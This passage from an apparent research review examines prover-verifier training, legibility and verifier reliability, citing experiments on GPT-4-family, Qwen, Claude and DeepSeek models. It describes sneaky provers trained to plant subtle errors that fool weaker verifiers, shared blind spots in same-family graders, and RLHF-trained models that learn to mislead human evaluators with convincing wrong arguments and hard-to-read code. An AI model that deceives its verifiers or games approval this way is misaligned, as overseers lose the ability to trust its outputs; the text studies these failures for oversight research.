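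The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular one may be wrong. The estimator's size grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each split. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its construction uses the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

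The first version defined stability incorrectly, which affected the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether stability is necessary. They suggest that if mathematical claims turn out to be the unstable ones, debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for those claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

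## Training a strong model against a weak verifier

In OpenAI's experiment, published in July 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used two models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems, whose solutions are usually too short to hide an obfuscated argument. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, used about a thousand times as much computation for the prover as for the verifier. Both models then had a little extra training on mathematics, including derivations written by people. Leading models now solve such problems easily, but the experiment is still the main test of the argument because it trained a prover on a weaker verifier's scores and then had people judge the solutions.

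### The training loop

The problems came from Cobbe and colleagues' dataset, plus 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated. Kirchner and colleagues split them at random into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover. The verifier therefore never trained on the prover's problems and couldn't judge solutions by remembering the answers. Each round of training had four steps:

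1. The verifier trains on solutions to its half of the problems, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. In the first round, all of them come from the prover as it was before training.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning on the other half. Its prompt gives it the helpful or the sneaky role with equal probability, and its reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the answer is right.
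3. The newly trained prover writes solutions in both roles. These replace some of the older ones in the verifier's training data, so the total stays the same.
4. Both models go back to their original weights, and the next round begins.

The sneaky prompt is an instruction to enter a "dishonest mode" and include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid for the user.

Because the weights are reset, no skill carries over between rounds. A prover can do better in round 4 than in round 1 only if it faces a verifier with different training data or trains for longer, and both were true here. Kirchner and colleagues ended each round when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, which generally took longer in later rounds.

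The verifier learns by comparing solutions to the same problem. Its score V can be any number, whereas the scores in Theorem 1 lie between 0 and 1. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution,

loss = −log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)) + λ × (average of V²)

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first solution is the correct one. If the correct solution scores 1.5 and the incorrect one 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the first term is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the first term is 1.31. The second term keeps the scores centred near 0, since adding the same amount to both would not change the first term. (The published formula omits the minus sign, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

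### Rewards for the two roles

The prover's reward compares each solution with others that it wrote to the same problem in the same role. Let V′ be the solution's score minus the average score of that group. A solution fits the helpful role if its answer is correct and the sneaky role if its answer is incorrect. The formula that worked best, called the signed relative convincingness reward, is:

- V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution fits the role
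- −V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if V′ is 0 or below

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a correctness-gated reward, which is simply V if the solution fits the role and −2 if it doesn't. Suppose the prover writes four solutions with an average score of 0.8. The table shows what each would earn in either role under the two formulas:

| Solution | V | V′ | Signed, helpful | Signed, sneaky | Gated, helpful | Gated, sneaky |
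|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 2.0 | −2 |
| B, incorrect | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −2 | 1.2 |
| C, correct | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 | 0.4 | −2 |
| D, incorrect | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.4 |

Under the signed reward, the helpful prover gains only from A, which is correct and convincing, and the sneaky prover gains only from B, which is convincing but incorrect.

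In the helpful role, B earns −0.4 and C earns −1, so a fairly convincing wrong solution earns more than an unconvincing correct one, which the theorem's conditions rule out. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, the helpful prover even earns the most from a solution that scores just above average. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this departure from the theorem's conditions because they wanted to prioritize convincingness over fitting the role, and they found that doing so helped training converge. The gated reward satisfies the conditions but produced worse results.

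### How style can replace mathematics

Solution D shows the gated reward's weakness. The sneaky prover earns −0.4 for it, compared with −2 for any correct solution, so it gains a lot just by being wrong, even when the verifier isn't fooled. Under the signed reward, D earns the same −1 as an unconvincing correct solution, so the sneaky prover has to raise its score to earn more. The training runs are consistent with this. With the gated reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, but its scores rose more slowly than with the signed reward.

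A sneaky prover that doesn't need high scores has little incentive to write like the helpful one. If the two develop different styles, the verifier can judge solutions by style instead of mathematics, and the next sneaky prover can fool it by copying the helpful prover's style.

The signed reward encourages the sneaky prover to copy the helpful style early. Its wrong solutions then enter the verifier's training data, so the helpful style no longer guarantees a right answer there. This would explain why the two styles converged under the signed reward but stayed distinct under the gated one. With the gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5 onward.

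Style may not fully explain the gated reward's poor results. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions for the signed reward and reused that mix for the gated reward, which may also have needed more rounds. They did not ask people to judge any solutions from the gated runs.

### Whether the verifier became harder to fool

Within each round, both provers' scores rose steadily. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose too, but it slipped toward the end, possibly because the two provers shared weights and the sneaky one was learning to give wrong answers.

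Sharing weights might also explain why the sneaky prover took longer to succeed in later rounds. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers that had only the sneaky role, using the signed reward, the gated reward or the verifier's score alone. An attack with either of the first two rewards counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were incorrect and they scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. These attacks also tended to take longer against verifiers from later rounds, but attackers using the signed reward or the score alone could still fool the verifier until round 4.

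Part of the improvement comes from tuning, because Kirchner and colleagues chose the mix of old and new solutions based on whether the verifier became harder to fool from round to round. The attacks with other rewards are better evidence because the verifier had not trained against them, but they are only a small sample of what a prover might try.

In another test, the verifier had to pick the best of a set of the helpful prover's solutions, half of which were correct. Its top choice was correct more often in later rounds. The prover's rising accuracy can't explain this improvement, because the share of correct solutions was fixed. But the prover and the verifier both changed between rounds, so either clearer solutions or a better verifier could be responsible. To tell which, we would need a judge that had no part in the training, and the only such judges in this experiment were people.

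### Subtler mistakes

OpenAI's problem about Shawna's father, whose correct answer is 45, shows how the sneaky prover's mistakes changed. OpenAI published two of its solutions:

- Round 1: Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, and her father is 5 × 9 = 36.
- Round 3: Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15, and her father is 5 × 15 = 75.

A calculator is enough to catch the first mistake. In the second solution both multiplications are right, but Shawna's "three times as old" is applied to 5, a number that belongs to her father, instead of to Aliya's age, which is 3. To catch this mistake, the verifier has to compare the solution with the problem.

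Another solution from round 3 calculates how much two flatmates should each pay for paint. They have 1,150 square feet to cover, and a $50 gallon covers 400. They need 2.875 gallons, so they must buy three and pay $75 each. The solution's only error is in the division, where it gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to four gallons, for an answer of $100 each.

Progress was uneven. One high-scoring solution from early in round 1 contains almost no mathematics and is instead about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and whether the seller's relatives put him under pressure. A solution from late in round 3 also scored well, despite including the claim that November has 11 days.

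To measure the trend, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of short portions of each incorrect solution. The lowest rating in each solution stayed very low in every round, while the average rose. The later solutions therefore still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could detect, but more of the surrounding text was sound.

Kirchner and colleagues also report in their abstract that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, but this finding comes from the ten-person pilot study, which they describe as potentially flawed. People saw the rounds in order, so fatigue could explain the decline, though practice should have made them better at the later rounds. The pilot also produced the results for the prover rewarded on the score alone and one other plot, which shows people's accuracy when the verifier was as large as the prover. The main study did not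 include any of these solutions.

### Rewarding only the right answer

The main study compared the helpful prover with the same model before training and with a baseline trained only for correctness. A program, not a verifier model, checked each of the baseline's final answers against the ground-truth label, as in DeepSeek-AI's later training.

The baseline became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. The solutions later became largely unintelligible, although their answers were still correct. Accuracy fell sharply at 8,000 training steps, when the solutions reached the maximum length.

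Text can evidently help a model compute the right answer even if it is unintelligible or isn't a valid argument for that answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) showed this in a more controlled setting. They trained small models on artificial grade-school problems for which a program can check every step. One model learned from valid solutions and another from solutions with about a tenth of the text scrambled. On problems that took 23 operations, the first model got 58.0% right and the second got 60.1%, although none of the second model's solutions passed the check.

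For the main study, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors. Each worked for at most four hours and had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. Each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from every model, so guessing would be right about half the time. They got no feedback on their verdicts. The study excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgments, a little over 200 per person.

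The contractors could reliably judge solutions the model had written before training. They were less accurate and slower with the baseline's solutions, and the drop was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. According to OpenAI's summary, they made nearly twice as many errors.

The time limit makes the contractors' errors hard to interpret. Longer solutions take longer to read, and contractors had instructions to guess if time ran out. The errors may reflect the length of the baseline's solutions as much as their confusing style. Both matter to a busy reviewer, but someone with ten minutes might have reached the right verdict.

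The choice of problems could also have exaggerated the drop. Kirchner and colleagues left out problems for which they had only correct or only incorrect solutions. If they did this separately for each model, the problems left for an accurate model would tend to be harder, and its solutions harder to judge. The same effect should have made the helpful prover's solutions harder to judge as it became more accurate.

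### What happened to the helpful prover's solutions

Over the rounds of training, contractors became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were only as legible as those the model had written before training, but the model was far more accurate. The early rounds must therefore have lowered legibility, and later rounds restored it.

This is still a real difference from the baseline, which lost legibility as it trained. Helpful provers from later rounds had usually trained for longer than those from earlier rounds, yet people found their solutions easier to judge. Longer training can explain some of the gain in accuracy, but it probably doesn't explain the gain in legibility.

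The solutions to the problem about Shawna's father became easier for a weak verifier to check. Before training, the solution had two sentences, one for each multiplication. By round 5, it also gave Aliya's age, stated what would be calculated, and repeated each relationship from the problem before using it. The later solution is longer, but a reader can check each multiplication without looking back at the question.

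The incorrect solutions in the main study were the helpful prover's mistakes, not deliberate deceptions, so the study supports the claim that people can judge a model trained to be correct. Only the pilot provides evidence on whether they can catch a model trained to fool them.

It is also somewhat unclear which verdicts counted as right. Contractors were asked to evaluate "the validity of the whole solution", but the rest of the experiment counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right. If the contractors' verdicts were scored against the same labels, a contractor who rejected a solution with bad reasoning but a right final answer was marked wrong. Such cases are probably rare on problems this easy.

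### The size of the legibility tax

Kim and Lee report that in OpenAI's experiment the helpful prover was 60% accurate and the baseline was 80% accurate. By these figures, the legibility tax was about 20 percentage points, and the helpful prover gave about twice as many wrong answers as the baseline. OpenAI writes in its summary that its method achieved half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. Together with Kim and Lee's figures, this implies an accuracy of about 40% before training.

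Kirchner and colleagues think this may overstate the tax, because their prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. They also compared the helpful prover with a baseline whose solutions people struggled to read. A fairer comparison would use an earlier version of the baseline, which would have been less accurate but more legible, so that people could judge its solutions as well as the prover's. Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose when to stop training the baseline.

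Kim and Lee repeated the training in 2026 with open models, using Llama-2-7B as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They found a larger tax:

| | OpenAI's experiment | Kim and Lee's reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | about 40% (implied) | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correctness | about 80% | 57.0% |
| Helpful prover | about 60% | 22.3% |
| Share of the improvement kept | about 50% | 27% |

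Their prover had fewer than five times as many parameters as their verifier, so the capability gap was probably much smaller than OpenAI's. They also gave the sneaky prover the correct answer because training was too slow without it. They changed the verifier's loss, the scaling of its scores and the reinforcement learning method. Training stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores after eight passes through the data. The results show that the tax isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models, but there are too many differences to tell why it was larger here. The helpful prover's accuracy also rose and then fell within a round, as it had in OpenAI's experiment.

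Kim and Lee suspect that part of the tax arises because the helpful prover must write its checkable solution without first working through the problem privately. Their separate rewriting model reached 56.9% accuracy, almost the same as the solver whose solutions it rewrote. They did not ask people to judge any of the solutions, so this result shows only that rewriting barely changed the accuracy.

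One of Kim and Lee's examples suggests why a human study is needed. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the rewritten solution gives 42 and 3 × 42 = 126, then states the answer as 168. The sneaky version has the same two steps but states the answer as 126. Neither shows the final addition, so the verifier has to do it to tell which answer is right. Kim and Lee describe the later solutions as shorter and more structured, but this one is harder to check than the solver's original, which included the addition.

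Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, found a smaller loss of accuracy using readers about as capable as the model writing the reasoning. They cut off a model's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and had three other models finish it. The first model earned a reward each time one of them reached the first model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. On four reasoning benchmarks, this training reduced accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points for one model and 2.2 for another.

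Adding a reward for correct answers did not fully solve the problem. With both rewards, the first model, Qwen3-14B, averaged 49.8% accuracy, compared with 51.3% before training and 54.0% when trained only for correctness. Sivakumaran and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two rewards. OpenAI's prover did become more accurate with a combined reward, though it had much more room to improve on easy problems.

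Roytburg and colleagues found a related pattern when they compared existing models. Phi-3-Mini, one of their small monitors, was better at finding natural errors in the mathematical reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B than in that of the larger and more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors caught, was 0.63 on the smaller model's reasoning and 0.47 on the larger model's. The two models' errors may have differed in difficulty, so this comparison doesn't measure the tax. Roytburg and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off is inevitable or arises because developers haven't trained their models for legibility.

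### Known answers and harder problems

OpenAI's method needs a ground-truth label for every training problem, first to train the verifier and then to reward the prover. The experiment therefore doesn't cover training on questions that nobody can answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many labeled subjects might remain legible in subjects without labels, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

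Their labels also depend only on the final answer, which becomes a less reliable sign of good reasoning as problems get harder. Puduppully and colleagues measured this in the model that had learned only from valid solutions. Its training problems took up to 15 operations, and on new problems of that length, nearly every correct answer came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems they tested, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those solutions had no mistakes in arithmetic or format but used the wrong quantities, as the sneaky prover did when it multiplied by 5 instead of Aliya's age.

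The figure would probably be lower for ordinary problems. The answers in this test are whole numbers from 0 to 22, so a wrong method often gives the right answer by chance, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. The check is also strict enough to reject a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity happens to have the right value.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, applied the sneaky half of the game to harder mathematics and labeled each step instead of only the final answer. One model takes a correct step from a competition solution and tries to introduce an error that the verifier will miss. It earns 1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the verifier rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The verifier earns 1 for a right verdict and −1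 for a wrong one. Half of the steps it trains on are correct, and the rest come from current and past versions of the corrupting model, so that the verifier doesn't forget how to catch earlier kinds of errors.

Juneja and colleagues tested the verifier by using it to guide other models as they solved problems. They report that it improved accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the best verifier trained by other methods. The gain may be smaller, because the two methods' published averages for one of the four guided models can't both be right. Those averages differ by 12.6 points, but the methods are never more than 6.4 points apart on any benchmark. A plain average over the listed benchmarks and models gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

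A program labels each step right or wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution, so it may mislabel a valid step that takes another route. The verifier is also the same size as the model that corrupts the steps, and no helpful prover learns from its scores. The result supports training a verifier on adversarial mistakes, but it can't show whether a stronger model would learn to write clearer solutions to hard problems.

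## How large the capability gap should be

The verifier in OpenAI's main run was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation. Kirchner and colleagues also tried verifiers pretrained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation and as much as the same amount. This comparison is the most direct evidence on how the capability gap affects training, and the results were poor at both ends of the range.

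### Results by verifier size

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Course of training | Helpful prover |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable | Inaccurate and hard to read |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Much the same at every size | Accuracy rises over the rounds |
| Equal | Verifier does not become harder to fool | Accurate but hard to read |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's text degenerated in the first round. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens with repeated promises to define "useful concepts". The prover then calculates 3 × 5 as 190, switches from years to dollars, and gives 385 dollars as the answer.

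These results don't identify the best verifier size for human readers, because the main human study tested only the verifier 1/1,000 the size of the prover. They also don't show how large the verifier can be before legibility starts to suffer. The reported range of stable training ends at about 1/63 of the prover's size, and the next verifier is as large as the prover, so the limit could be anywhere in between.

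Within the stable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues gave each attacker up to 8,000 training steps. Against the verifier at 1/100, attackers succeeded only in the initial round, and none of the three kinds succeeded after that. The verifier at 1/1,000, by contrast, remained vulnerable to two of the three until round 4. (An attacker trained on the score alone counted as successful once its accuracy fell below 20%.)

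The pattern was similar when the prover trained on the verifier's score with no assigned role. Up to 1/100 of the prover's size, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. Verifiers between about 1/300 and 1/100 of its size benefited most from this training, while smaller verifiers and the one equal in size to the prover benefited less. But this training did not significantly improve people's judgements, so a verifier can become harder to fool without making the prover more legible.

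Kirchner and colleagues caution that poor settings may explain the failures at the extremes. They tuned the mix of old and new solutions for the 1/1,000-size verifier and reused it for the other sizes. The runs at the extremes also lasted a fixed 8,000 steps per round, whereas the main run ended each round once the sneaky prover had caught up. Solutions from the baseline trained only for correctness had become largely unintelligible after about that many steps, so long training could partly explain the poor legibility at equal size. However, Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between fixed-length rounds and early stopping. The only human judgements of the equal-size run come from the flawed ten-person pilot.

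### Two explanations for the failure at equal size

A verifier as strong as the prover may work out for itself whether many answers are correct, so it has little need to read the reasoning. In the illustrative model, this reduces the prover's reward for clarity. That would explain why the prover became accurate but its reasoning became hard to read.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. The verifier then struggles to become robust, however much it trains on the prover's earlier tricks. This explains the lack of progress in robustness better than the poor legibility, because a verifier that stays easy to fool wouldn't necessarily reward confusing solutions.

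The lack of progress could also fit the first explanation, since a verifier that can already solve most of the problems is hard to fool from the start and has little room to improve. But OpenAI's verifier returns a score without writing out any working, which limits how many problems it can solve on its own, even when it is as large as the prover.

Several observations would help to separate the two:

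| Observation at equal size | If the verifier doesn't need to read | If the prover predicts its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| How often the sneaky prover succeeds | Rarely, even in the first round | Often, in every round |
| Effect of deleting the reasoning and keeping the answer | Verdicts stay about as accurate | Verdicts become less accurate |
| Effect of using an equally strong verifier from another model family | Legibility stays poor | The verifier becomes harder to fool |
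| Effect of using problems the verifier can't solve | Legibility improves | The sneaky prover still succeeds |

Kirchner and colleagues did not make the last three comparisons. Other experiments show that similar models do share mistakes, which a sneaky prover would need. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same set of wrong answers to questions about medical images. The six models had written these answers themselves, but they weren't told which model wrote which. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had written it. At those odds, a verifier that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

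In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Reinforcement learning on reasoning had a similar effect on two families of Qwen models. One possible reason is that these models have already caught the errors they can see while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

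Shared mistakes don't rule out the first explanation, though, because a verifier that solves the problem itself can make the same mistake as the prover. Both explanations may be true of the same verifier, which wouldn't need the prover's reasoning when its own answer is right and would be easy to predict when its answer is wrong.

Errors can also be hard to catch for reasons other than similarity between the prover and verifier. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 was worse at catching errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions than in its own. This fits Zhou and colleagues' results for strong provers. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three verifiers compared in this way, marked most steps correct whichever model had written them.

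### When the verifier is too weak

A weak verifier's acceptance can be misleading even when the verifier is selective. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one language model, the prover, defends an answer to a multiple-choice question, and another, the verifier, challenges it. The prover gives its answer with three to five supporting claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or questions the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. An answer counts as high-confidence if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

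On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the method worked well with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. High-confidence answers were right 84.2% of the time and the rest 52.2%, a difference of 32 percentage points. When Sonnet was both prover and verifier in a single response, the difference was only 13.6 points. The weaker but separate verifier was therefore more informative than Sonnet's check on its own answers.

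The same pair failed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields:

| Prover and verifier | Share of answers that were high-confidence | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

With Haiku as the verifier, the answers it accepted were less accurate than those it didn't. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted claims it couldn't evaluate. The reversal may be due to chance, since the difference is only about two standard errors if this pair answered the same 513 questions as the strongest pair. It is safer to conclude that Haiku's acceptance was no longer evidence that an answer was right.

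The prover and the verifier both change from row to row, so this comparison doesn't isolate the capability gap. With the same prover, Haiku was informative on one set of questions but not the other, which suggests that the verifier's ability relative to the questions matters as well as its ability relative to the prover. Even the strongest pair's results varied by subject. In mathematics, high-confidence answers were 49 points more accurate than the rest, but in engineering, which had only 25 questions, they were 24 points less accurate.

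Sedoc and colleagues trained neither model, and they assume the prover defends the answer it considers best. A prover trained to get its answers accepted could do more damage, because it could learn to make claims the verifier can't evaluate.

There may be a lower limit on the verifier's capability in training too. Kim and Lee tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, a third as many as in their main experiments, and saw only limited improvement in legibility. They judged this by reading the solutions rather than measuring it, and parameter counts can't be converted directly into OpenAI's scale of pretraining computation.

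### Grading the proof instead of the answer

The argument for a gap assumes that a verifier will stop reading the justification if it can settle the answer itself, but whether it does depends on what it has to judge. If the task is to prove a given statement, the verifier already knows the statement is true but can't tell from that whether the proof is valid, so it has to read the proof however strong it is.

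Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model this way at DeepSeek-AI. Their verifier receives a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any flaws, and gives a score:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step clearly shown
- 0.5 for a proof that is generally correct but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or severe omissions

The scale rewards clarity directly, since a correct proof that skips details scores only 0.5. If a problem asks for a numerical answer, the solution must also prove that the answer is right.

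To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The verifier's reward was

1 − |its score − the expert's score|

provided that its response followed the required format. This left a loophole. A verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score earned the full reward even if it had invented the flaw.

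Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second check, called meta-verification. Mathematicians rated the verifier's analyses on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the verifier's score. A model trained on these ratings then graded new analyses, and the verifier's reward was multiplied by that grade, so inventing a flaw could reduce the reward to zero. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. The same model measured this improvement and graded the verifier during training, so some of the gain could come from the verifier learning what that model grades highly.

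The prover writes a proof and then an assessment of it. If R is the verifier's score for the proof, its reward is

0.76 × R + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its assessment)

A fatally flawed proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the prover describes the flaws accurately and scores the proof 0, but nothing if the prover claims it is perfect. Shao and colleagues added this reward for accurate self-assessment because the prover tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

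The two models were the same size, because in each round of training the prover started from the parameters of the newly trained verifier. Shao and colleagues instead created a gap in computation by running the verifier many times on each new proof. More attempts are more likely to find a real flaw, and confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If enough analyses agreed on the lowest score and meta-verification confirmed them, that score became the proof's label. If no analysis contained a confirmed flaw, the label was 1. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure. The procedure risks treating a flawed proof as an example of a perfect one if every analysis misses the flaw.

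For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

These results show that training can work when the prover and verifier are the same size, but they don't show why OpenAI's equal-size run failed. DeepSeek's verifier wrote out its reasoning and learned from experts' judgements of whole proofs, while OpenAI's learned from final answers. DeepSeek also had no sneaky prover, so its verifier never faced deliberate deception. Shao and colleagues did not test whether training made proofs easier for people to check. A strong verifier can require every detail it needs and still accept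 a step that a weaker reader can't follow. A capability gap may therefore help make proofs clear to weaker readers, even when it isn't needed to make the verifier read them.

### How reliable equal-size proof graders are

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used a similar reward for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra but left out the term for self-assessment. Their system for the 2026 IMO combined three versions of the model: the general release, one trained further on examples of proofs and verdicts, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each of the two specialised versions checked every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 checks.

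Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule and several alternatives on 300 proofs. A jury of three models from other companies decided which proofs were correct:

| Verifier | Verdicts required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Version trained on examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
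| Both specialised versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialised versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

So verifiers of the prover's size can be nearly sound on such proofs, but only by rejecting most correct ones. This is tolerable in a search, where a rejected proof can still be revised. It would matter more if the same rule supplied the reward, because those correct proofs would receive none. Typical cases are also easier than the percentages suggest, since Moshkov and colleagues deliberately included many hard, high-scoring proofs.

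Combining the two specialised versions helped because they missed different errors. The version trained on examples accepted eight incorrect proofs, and the other version rejected six of them. Of the remaining two proofs, one had only a minor formal defect. The other was plainly wrong, since there is a counterexample to its claimed answer. All three versions still gave it full marks eight times out of eight, so repeating the check doesn't help with an error that the verifier misses every time.

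The system scored 30 of 42 points at the IMO, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own verifiers and the outside jury had both estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from two problems, where they scored the proofs higher than the official graders, who gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot" in model-based verification. The jury's models came from three other companies, so choosing a verifier from another model family may reduce shared mistakes without eliminating them.

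Human graders still appear to be more consistent than language models. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7 (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026). Two human experts agreed with each other more closely than any of 20 language models agreed with the human grades. The experts' agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their grades were within one point 85% of the time. Choosing among eight grades is harder than deciding whether a proof is valid, and 48 solutions is a small sample. But people planted these errors to match a marking scheme, whereas a prover trained on a model's grades could learn to make errors that model tends to miss.

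## Justifications that convince without being correct

A prover can get more solutions accepted by writing clearly or by learning to write mistakes that the verifier misses. Premise 4 holds only if writing clearly is easier.

Suppose the prover's reward depends only on acceptance. Let p be the share of its solutions that are correct, t the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and f the share of incorrect ones that it accepts. Then

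share accepted = p × t + (1 − p) × f

The prover can raise this share in three ways:

| Change in the prover | Extra acceptance for each point of change |
|---|---|
| More of its solutions are correct (p rises) | t − f |
| Its correct solutions are easier to accept (t rises) | p |
| Its wrong solutions are more convincing (f rises) | 1 − p |

For small changes, training therefore favours accuracy and clarity over deception if

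(t − f) × Δp + p × Δt > (1 − p) × Δf

where each Δ is the change that the same amount of training could achieve. Deception pays best on problems the prover usually gets wrong, because 1 − p is large there. It also reinforces itself. As f approaches t, a right answer has less and less advantage over a wrong one, so the reward for being right shrinks.

### An early result with people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes people worse at judging its output. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the programming task, a second model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether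 each one worked, using tests they could write and run themselves.

The rewards used in training imitated human approval. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

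Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose and evaluators made more errors:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

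The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes for reading, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on earlier ones. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

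Before training, the reading model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves. After training, they were more consistent, and evaluators found their invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of those tests, yet evaluators could easily find its mistake. The programming reward depended only on running the code, so readable programs earned no extra reward.

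### Problems with that experiment

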